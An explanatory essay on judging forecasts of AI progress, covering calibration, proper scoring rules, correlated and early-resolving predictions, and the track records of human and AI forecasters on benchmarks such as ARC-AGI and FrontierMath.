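Forecasters are well calibrated if about 30% of the claims they give a 30% probability come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that come true than to claims that don't.

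A forecaster can be good at discrimination but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. It rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and after 7% of those below 20%. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones fairly well, but their high probabilities were much too high. They could have fixed this by saying 50% when they would have said 80% or more, but this kind of adjustment can't make up for an inability to discriminate.

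*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite case, in which one of 100 cardinals is about to become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast looks less well calibrated, because one front-runner in five won instead of one in ten, but it is far more useful.

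Statisticians want forecasts to be as definite as possible while staying calibrated. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes this goal as maximizing "sharpness". A good scoring rule accounts for both calibration and sharpness.

### Why honesty gives the best score

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the claim comes true and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is (p − y)². A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. (Brier's original version also added the squared error for the opposite outcome, so its scores for yes-or-no questions are twice as large.) In the papal example, the forecaster who says 1% for everyone scores 0.0099 and the one who picks out front-runners scores 0.0085, so the more useful forecast gets the better score.

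Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has an 80% chance of being true and states a probability of p. The expected score is 0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × p².

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

If a forecaster believes the probability is b but states p, the expected score is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is the penalty for stating something other than b, and it is zero only when p equals b. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if, as here, the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score.

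Some rules that look reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain gap between p and y, the forecaster in the example would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% isn't strictly proper either, because 51% and 99% get the same score. Brier wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" in these ways.

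The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. As a penalty, it is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the same formula developers use to train language models. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is very confident and wrong. Someone who gives 99% to a claim that turns out to be false gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. At 100%, the Brier score rises only to 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

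### The seven predictions under both rules

If the commenter is well calibrated, 4.74 of the seven predictions should hold on average. The expected Brier score is then the average of b(1 − b) over the seven, which is 0.212. That is only a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, because most of the confidences are not far from 50%.

| Scenario | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
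| All seven hold | 0.111 | 0.40 |
| Only the first fails | 0.196 | 0.60 |
| The last four fail | 0.245 | 0.67 |
| The first three fail | 0.331 | 0.89 |
| All seven fail | 0.465 | 1.16 |
| *Always saying 50%* | *0.250* | *0.69* |

For the scenario in which only the first prediction fails, the arithmetic is

(0.80² + 0.25² + 0.28² + 0.33² + 0.35² + 0.40² + 0.45²) / 7 = 1.3748 / 7 = 0.196

The first term is 0.80 squared because the commenter gave 80% to something that turned out false. Each of the others is the squared difference between the stated confidence and 100%.

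Several of the predictions remain open, so these are only scenarios. The table shows which predictions could hurt the commenter's score most. A failure at confidence p raises the sum by 2p − 1, which is 0.6 for the first prediction and 0.1 for Go. The commenter could therefore be wrong about all four predictions that limit data and still narrowly beat a coin. Being wrong about invention and both kinds of advice would raise the sum much more, and the evidence so far suggests that each of those predictions is more likely than not to fail.

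These scores can't fairly be compared with those from a forecasting tournament. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same questions, since some questions are easier than others. A forecaster in a desert who says every day that it won't rain will have an excellent Brier score. Paleka and colleagues add that even an average over a mixed set can mislead, because it gives little credit for skill with rare events. In their example, half the questions have a 50% chance and half a 5% chance, and perfect foresight on the 5% questions improves the average less than a moderate improvement on the 50% questions. A fair comparison would be with another forecaster who gave probabilities for the same seven claims, such as a critic who said 30% for each. If the first three failed and the rest held, that critic would score 0.319, slightly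 better than the commenter.

### Seven claims that rest on one idea

With only seven outcomes, the Brier score depends heavily on chance. Even if the predictions were independent and perfectly calibrated, its standard deviation would be about 0.064. Chance alone could easily produce any score from 0.15 to 0.28, and a score of 0.331 would be unlucky but plausible.

But the seven predictions aren't independent. They all follow from the view that present methods lack something people have, and that only a very large discovery can supply it. Most of the predictions should hold if that view is right, and most could fail if it is wrong.

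A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the shared view has a 60% chance of being right, and each prediction has a 95% chance of coming true if the view is right and a 27% chance if it is wrong. Each prediction then has a 68% chance overall, close to the commenter's average.

| Result | If independent | With the shared view |
|---|---|---|
| All seven hold | 7% | 42% |
| Five or more fail | 4% | 29% |

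The expected number of successes is the same in both columns, but extreme results become common when the claims are linked. The correlation ρ between any two claims is about 0.51, so the seven carry about as much information about the forecaster's calibration as 7 / (1 + 6ρ) ≈ 1.7 independent claims. A clean sweep or a string of failures would therefore be weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill, or lack of it, than it looks.

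Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts about American politics made shortly before the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. Someone who mainly wants to finish first in a contest can pick one winner, treat that as certain, and answer every question accordingly, which does very well about half the time. The winner of one 2022 contest said he had arranged his answers to maximize his chance of winning, not the chance that each was right. Nothing suggests the commenter did this, and confidences of 55% to 80% would be a strange choice for someone who did. But people tend to remember forecasters whose one big bet succeeded, so some of the forecasters they remember were probably lucky.

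Statistical tests often ignore links between questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares forecasts from AI models and people, acknowledges that its tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence that one forecaster is better than another. Its questions come from many fields, which reduces the problem, but a list of seven claims about one technology lacks that variety.

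### Refutations tend to come first

A claim that a milestone needs a breakthrough can be refuted as soon as the milestone is reached without one, but it can be supported only after a breakthrough happens. The claims judges have been able to settle at any given time are therefore a sample biased toward refuted ones.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 necessity claims, each with 70% confidence. In the end, 70 will hold and 30 will fail. After a few years, though, judges might have settled half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. The record would then show 15 failures and 7 successes, and the forecaster would appear to be right 32% of the time. An unusually early breakthrough could bias the record in the other direction, because it would settle every claim whose milestone had not yet arrived.

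*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) studied the general version of this problem by simulating 100,000 events that could happen at any time and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Until the last deadline had passed, the events with known outcomes had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. Lehmann found the same distortion in 435,259 real Metaculus forecasts. Only 35 of about 2,000 questions had deadlines after he collected the data, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points.

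For example, in 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was under 10%. Someone who looks only at earthquakes that have happened would conclude that the forecast was too low, but places that have had no large earthquake can't count as successes until 2038. Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, even if others already have known answers. The commenter's predictions have no deadlines, so nobody could score them under this rule.

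Early resolution can also change what people forecast. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use the example of a best-of-three match in which Alice leads Bob by one game. Alice can win the match in the next game, while Bob needs to win two more. A forecaster who prefers rewards sooner will care more about being right if the match ends early, and so will overstate Alice's chances.

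A necessity claim is in Bob's position if refutation comes sooner than support. Suppose a forecaster believes such a claim with probability b and gives an early score 1 + r times as much weight as a late one. Under the Brier rule, the best report is then

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 + r))

With b at 80% and r at 0.5, this gives 73%. The scoring rule is no longer proper, only because some of the scores arrive later.

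Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on 202 active Metaculus forecasters. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could happen early. For events that could happen early and did happen 70% of the time, the forecast was about 79%. A general tendency to expect things too soon could explain part of this, but in a limited set of questions that asked whether something would not happen, forecasts were too low, as the theory predicts. Half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to grow with longer waits.

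The scoring rules on some platforms add to the distortion. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that one rule can reward a forecaster for initially entering 100% when the true probability is 1%, on a question that would be answered "yes" if it closed early. The commenter wrote on a forum with no formal score, so any such pressure was probably weak, though people can still gain a reputation from being right early.

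### Questions that a judge can settle

A single ruling on what counts as a breakthrough could also decide all seven predictions. Suppose a judge finds that AI has reached the first three milestones and expects the other four predictions to hold. If the judge rules that no breakthrough has occurred, the commenter scores 0.331. If the judge rules that the reasoning models of 2024 were the breakthrough, all seven predictions hold, because AI had reached none of the milestones before those models. The score is then 0.111, about a third as high.

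Ordinary forecasting questions rarely leave this much to the judge. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unambiguous and timely resolution among the main qualities of a good question, and reports that people with AI assistance typically resolved a question in 6 to 12 minutes. But Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when a search-based AI system decides the answers, and repeated disputes on the betting site Polymarket. A forecaster who expects such mistakes should allow for them. If the commenter is 80% sure of a claim but thinks the judge will rule incorrectly one time in ten, the chance of a favorable ruling is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

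A better version of the first prediction might be that by the end of 2035, no general AI system will have made three discoveries in laboratory science that a panel of named scientists considers original and important. For each discovery, the AI would have to choose the question, propose the explanation and plan the experiments. The prediction would be void if, before it is settled, the panel finds that a single advance has cut the computing power or the data needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of 100.

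The deadline guarantees that the question will get an answer. Hoga and Lehmann consider waiting for a fixed date the best of four remedies in most fields. The other three are larger rewards for later scores, no rewards at all, and correcting the forecasts afterwards. Asking about several dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2040, would recover some of the information that a single date loses. The threshold of a hundredth is arbitrary, but forecasters would know it in advance. It covers data as well as computing power so that a large advance in data efficiency would count. Naming the judges beforehand keeps either side from choosing sympathetic ones later.

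#### What voiding changes

Voiding turns the prediction into an estimate of how likely the milestone is if no breakthrough comes first. If the question has probability c of not being voided, voiding multiplies the expected score by c. The honest conditional probability is therefore still the best answer, provided that the forecaster can't influence whether the question is voided.

Voiding the prediction if a breakthrough comes first changes its probability, so a forecaster would be wrong to reuse the original confidence. Suppose that by 2035 there is a 15% chance that the milestone comes first, a 50% chance that a breakthrough comes first, and a 35% chance that neither happens. Without voiding, the prediction holds in the last two cases, so its probability is 85%. With voiding, the middle case drops out, and the probability is 35 / (15 + 35), or 70%.

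Conditional questions have a subtler weakness when people use them to decide whether a breakthrough is necessary, because the futures without one may differ from the others in many ways. For example, researchers may not have looked for a breakthrough because the transformer kept improving, as Genewein and colleagues' account of paradigm shifts implies. AI might then reach the milestone in most of the futures without a breakthrough, even though present methods would have failed in many of the others. Also, if half of such questions become void, forecasters need twice as many to build the same record.

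### Checks that need no outcome

Researchers can check the stated confidences for errors before the predictions resolve. A forecast that passes these checks may still be inaccurate.

One check is how much forecasters differ. Tetlock and Karger split the variation in their expert panel's forecasts into two parts. One is the uncertainty that each expert expresses, and the other is the disagreement between experts. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of one person's forecast, then

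total variance = average of σ² + variance of μ

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance within their forecasts is 100 and the variance between them is also 100, so each accounts for half of the total. In the panel's actual forecasts, across all the questions that let experts state a range, 49% of the variation was within forecasters and 51% was between them.

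So a typical expert's own range reflects only about half of the uncertainty in the whole panel. Since the experts are forecasting the same quantity, their disagreement also means that many of them must be some way off, though it doesn't show which ones. Agreement wouldn't prove them right either, because they might all have read the same papers.

Consistency across wordings is a stricter test, since it can reveal a definite mistake. Suppose someone gives 80% to the claim that a milestone needs a breakthrough and, when asked later, 30% to the claim that it doesn't. The two should add up to 100%. Changing them to 75% and 25% would lower the total Brier score by 0.005, which is an improvement, whether or not the milestone needs a breakthrough. AI Impacts' respondents failed a similar test as a group when they put the automation of all occupations 69 years after that of all tasks. The commenter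 gave only one wording of each claim, so applying this test to the list would require asking more questions.

Changes in a forecaster's probabilities should also be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident now. If a forecaster starts at probability p and ends up certain of the answer, the squared changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.16 at 80%. A forecaster who drops from 80% to 40% after one disappointing model and returns to 80% after the next has already reached 0.32 and is no closer to an answer. This can happen once by chance, but a forecaster who does it habitually is overreacting to news. Never changing the forecast is no better, particularly after a year like 2026.

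### What pooling does to confidence

Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves the score. If two people assign a claim probabilities of 80% and 40%, the pooled forecast is 60%. If the claim turns out to be true, their individual Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the pooled forecast scores 0.16. If it turns out to be false, the individual average is 0.40 and the pooled score is 0.36. The improvement is 0.04 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the individual forecasts. The pooled forecast can still score worse than the best individual forecaster, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

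Averaging also pulls strong opinions toward the middle, as in AI Impacts' combined curve. When forecasters estimate a quantity, averaging gives the pooled forecast a wider range than a typical member's. In Tetlock and Karger's question about work hours in 2030, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the pooled forecast's were 7.3% and 34.6%.

An average of several forecasts can be too cautious even if every forecaster is well calibrated. Tetlock and Karger cite this result from earlier statistical work. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their forecast to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and reach 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average is still 80%. Some people who combine forecasts correct for this by moving the average further from 50%.

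How far to push the combined forecast past 80% depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both forecasters had relied on the same experiment, the right answer would be 80%. Most people who forecast AI breakthroughs have seen the same public models, charts and papers, so agreement among a hundred of them adds much less than a hundred independent judgments would. If a group agrees with the commenter's 80%, their combined forecast should probably stay fairly close to it, unless some of them know something the others don't.

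## The track record of AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

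| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so underestimating their likelihood was closer to one big mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

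Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The specialists lost their lead partly because they did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 320,000, and the true figure was about 10,000. Specialists expected faster change in AI too, and that made them less wrong about it than superforecasters. Their better results on AI may therefore owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject.

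Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well, though assuming no change would have given terrible forecasts for the AI benchmarks.

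### Forecasts from 2025 and what followed

By 2025 forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress, but many still underestimated how much more was coming. In October 2026 Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He had made some of his forecasts as a member of the institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
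|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Much too slow |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
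| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | A little slow |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect | About right |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most people's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. That was about five years ahead of the median forecast, but the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The problems also change over time, which may be why Todd gives a higher figure for the same year.

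Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points when it was about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If the odds of solving a problem double every three months, a score of 2% becomes 4% after three months and 40% after another year.

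The leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Events they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. That error is small in months, but the wait could still be three times as long as predicted. *AI 2027* also did well, with actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

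Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, but people forecasting less than about a year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It was too low by about 13 percentage points on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, which tests hacking. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, so some of his error was avoidable.

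### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can also go wrong by allowing too little room for error. Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best AI would beat in a major programming contest. Readers could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right, but Carlini (2025) found that their ranges overlapped so little that at least half of them had to be wrong, whatever the answer turned out to be.

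Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, so bad luck on one question probably doesn't explain it. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others didn't expect AI to beat half of the contestants by 2027, though OpenAI's o1 could probably already do so. Carlini's readers may not be typical, but they presumably follow AI more closely than most people.

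Their answers about the transformer are especially odd. They were almost certain that it would still be the dominant design in 2027, and highly confident that it would not be in 2030. By 2027 it will have gone ten years without being replaced, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/14 chance, or 21%, that it is replaced in the next three. Someone with a particular successor in mind could reasonably give a higher chance. Perhaps the forecasters were so confident because 2030 felt far away. The commenter seems cautious by comparison, with confidences from 55% to 80%.

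### The AI Impacts milestones, judged twice

AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022, and Alexander's 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly* compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts from the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 looked very good, with six milestones arriving before their median date and six after. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 forecasts looked very poor, because nine milestones had arrived early and none late. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

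| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Mid-2024 | 2032 | Not yet |

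The contrast is partly due to when Alexander judged the forecasts. Every median date from the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so in mid-2023 a milestone could be early but not yet late, and the count of nine to none was certain to be lopsided. The eight extreme misses are harder to dismiss, since a well-calibrated group would expect at most about three among 32 milestones. But the misses weren't independent, because ChatGPT reached five milestones at once.

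Some of the 2016 forecasts have proved wrong. Nobody could fault the forecast of 2066 for theorems in 2023, but OpenAI's unit distance result came 40 years before that date. The Go forecast was too early. From 2016 to 2022, the median date for such theorems moved 29 years closer, while the date for learning Go from few games moved more than seven years further away. The date for beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice also moved six years further away. Even allowing for the lack of any incentive to attempt the Go milestone, the researchers underestimated AI on mathematics and overestimated it on learning from little data, the subject of four of the commenter's seven predictions.

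Judges also have a lot of freedom. They counted the poker milestone because the program Pluribus beat leading professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019. On that reading, the 2022 researchers predicted five years for something that had already happened. But Pluribus never played in the World Series, and a judge who required a tournament win could still call the milestone open. The judges were strict about StarCraft. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals and later, in 2019, outranked 99.8% of active players, but they didn't accept that as beating the best. A more lenient ruling would have made the 2016 forecast of 2020 look excellent. Alexander's own tables also disagree. His comparison for 2016 lists transcribing speech as well as a person does and building a 3D model from video as achieved, but his comparison for 2022 lists both as not achieved.

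He suspects that many respondents had no real forecast in mind and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. If "hard but not hopeless" always means about seven years, then for a milestone that arrives in 2023, a forecast made in 2016 will look accurate and one made in 2022 will look about six years too late. The median date did move three years later over the six years between the surveys, about half the shift we would see if respondents always gave the same number of years.

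### Six claims that AI could not do something without a new approach

Few people have tracked how necessity claims turned out. The table lists six claims, with their dates, about what language models, or AI more generally, could not do soon or could not do without new ideas. They come from the 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that introduced the MATH benchmark, from LeCun and Marcus, and from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests on François Chollet's puzzles. Marcus set a deadline without naming a missing invention, but he had long argued that AI needed more than larger neural networks.

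| Claim | What happened | What changed first |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues: larger models alone won't solve MATH, which will probably take new algorithms | The best score rose from 7% to 50% by mid-2022 and to about 95% by late 2024 | Written steps, voting among answers and more mathematical text, then reasoning models |
| January 2022, LeCun: a model trained only on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by early 2023 | More scale, and tuning with human ratings |
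| May 2022, Marcus: in 2029, AI will still fail at least three of five tasks, including cooking in any kitchen and turning any published proof into checkable code | The cooking claim still holds, and the claim about proofs looks close to failing | Reasoning models and agents |
| June 2024, ARC Prize: progress has stalled, and ARC-AGI-1 needs new ideas | OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with more computation, in December 2024 | Reasoning models |
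| December 2025, ARC Prize: solving ARC-AGI-2 cheaply still needs new science | Four teams passed 85% on limited hardware by December 2026 | Better open models and many engineering changes |
| December 2025, ARC Prize: ARC-AGI-3 will require new ideas | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one setup in September 2026 | A stronger model and better handling of memory |

#### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On the first version, released in 2019, language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, even though they had become vastly larger in scale. Reasoning models then did well within months. So those who doubted that larger pretrained models would be enough were right.

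Whether this supports the commenter depends on how significant an invention reasoning was. ARC Prize (2025) considers the invention and scaling up of reasoning comparable to that of the transformer, a much higher estimate of its importance than the tenfold gain in computing power cited earlier. Even by that estimate, reasoning was not "substantially more significant" than the transformer, so AI systems beat the first version of ARC without the kind of breakthrough the commenter had in mind.

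ARC Prize launched the second version in March 2025. At the end of that year, the contest's winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, while a system that repeatedly revised the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. ARC Prize thought accuracy was now mainly an engineering problem, but improving efficiency still required "science and ideas".

A year later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85% with programs that run offline, and that the winner had reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four modest chips for 12 hours. Its agents wrote and tested programs to solve the puzzles, while another agent revised their answers. To fit an open model with 176 billion weights onto the hardware, the system removed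 some parts of the network and stored others at three bits per weight. Frieder concludes that no single component was decisive. If this system is typical, most of the progress that ARC Prize had expected to come from science came from engineering.

#### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People in ARC Prize's tests could solve all of the games. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at other work.

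Part of the problem was the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and shorten old parts of a long conversation. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

GPT-6 Astra followed five weeks later. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep notes of its choosing, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard software, 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved. No one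 had yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize for open systems on limited hardware.

ARC Prize could call better memory a new idea, because it never specified how new an idea had to be. But by the commenter's standard, preserving a model's notes and reasoning is a minor change. The result also weakens a claim in the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that the reasoning of leading models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", because the games were new to the models, although companies may have trained them on similar ones.

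This is some of the best evidence against the commenter's doubts about learning from little experience. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for these games without training any weights on them. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. A pretrained model can apparently learn a simple new game from about as many moves as a person needs. Go and Diplomacy are far deeper than these games, and driving adds fast physical control, so this result doesn't refute the last four predictions. But frozen weights look like less of an obstacle to those tasks than they did in 2023.

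#### What counts as holding

The claims about MATH and ARC-AGI-1 held if any notable change of method counts as a new approach, but failed if only an advance bigger than the transformer counts. Marcus's claim is still open, and its outcome will also depend on his other three tasks. Claims that current methods are enough can be just as hard to judge. In April 2022 a Metaculus user, whom Alexander quotes, wrote that progress was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore" and that Google could improve on any language benchmark by adding chips. Scores kept rising, but partly because of reasoning training, which involved more than adding chips.

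Even a prediction about a single event can be hard to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, she found it "a bit more ambiguous" (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

Selection distorts any tally of such claims. People still repeat LeCun's example of the table because it failed so quickly, but they have no reason to mention a cautious claim that held for ten years. Three of the six claims come from ARC Prize, which builds each test out of tasks that people find easy and the latest models can't do. The tests are obvious targets for developers, and the foundation offers prize money for solving them. Once developers beat one version, the foundation designs another. The fourth, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test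 whether AI can create new ideas. A list of failed ARC claims therefore partly measures how quickly developers solve the problems ARC Prize sets for them.

Optimistic forecasts have failed too. In *2025 in AI predictions*, one forecaster expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of that year, but the best score was 37.2%. Six examples chosen for being well documented can't supply a failure rate, especially since claims that a breakthrough is necessary tend to be refuted sooner than they are confirmed. The examples do show that critics have often been right that something was missing but wrong about how large the gap was.

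### Does accuracy over a few years carry over to decades?

The tournament's organizers hoped to use the resolved questions to work out whose long-run forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate participants therefore don't share a position that others could adopt. Their skill may still carry over to long-run forecasts, but nobody can check this yet because the long-run questions haven't been resolved.

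The next group of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while specialists gave 9%. The specialists' better results on AI so far are only a weak reason to take their figure more seriously, since the same tendency to expect rapid change made their climate forecasts less accurate.

Another method is to look for nearer events that ought to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their long-run forecasts. People who disagree about the seven predictions could do the same, for example by agreeing now on how much each person's confidence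 would change if a laboratory trained a strong Go program on 36,500 games.

Long-run forecasts can also fail in one part while the rest holds up. In 2020 Cotra projected spending on computing, the price of chips and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when AI would match people. Her median was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. The forecast was therefore most wrong about the supply of new ideas, the part that matters most for claims that a milestone needs a breakthrough. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, only partly because of algorithms.

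Metaculus users have been less steady. Their date for one version of general AI began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose, and then fell again in April 2022. Alexander thinks the papers published that month mostly confirmed what people already expected. Metaculus forecasts beat Laplace's rule on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, but by a smaller margin than across all 1,373 questions he cites. AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

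### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become good enough at forecasting to offer a second opinion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines several models' forecasts and has another model review the reasoning. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

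Metaculus compares people and AI on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the gap between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
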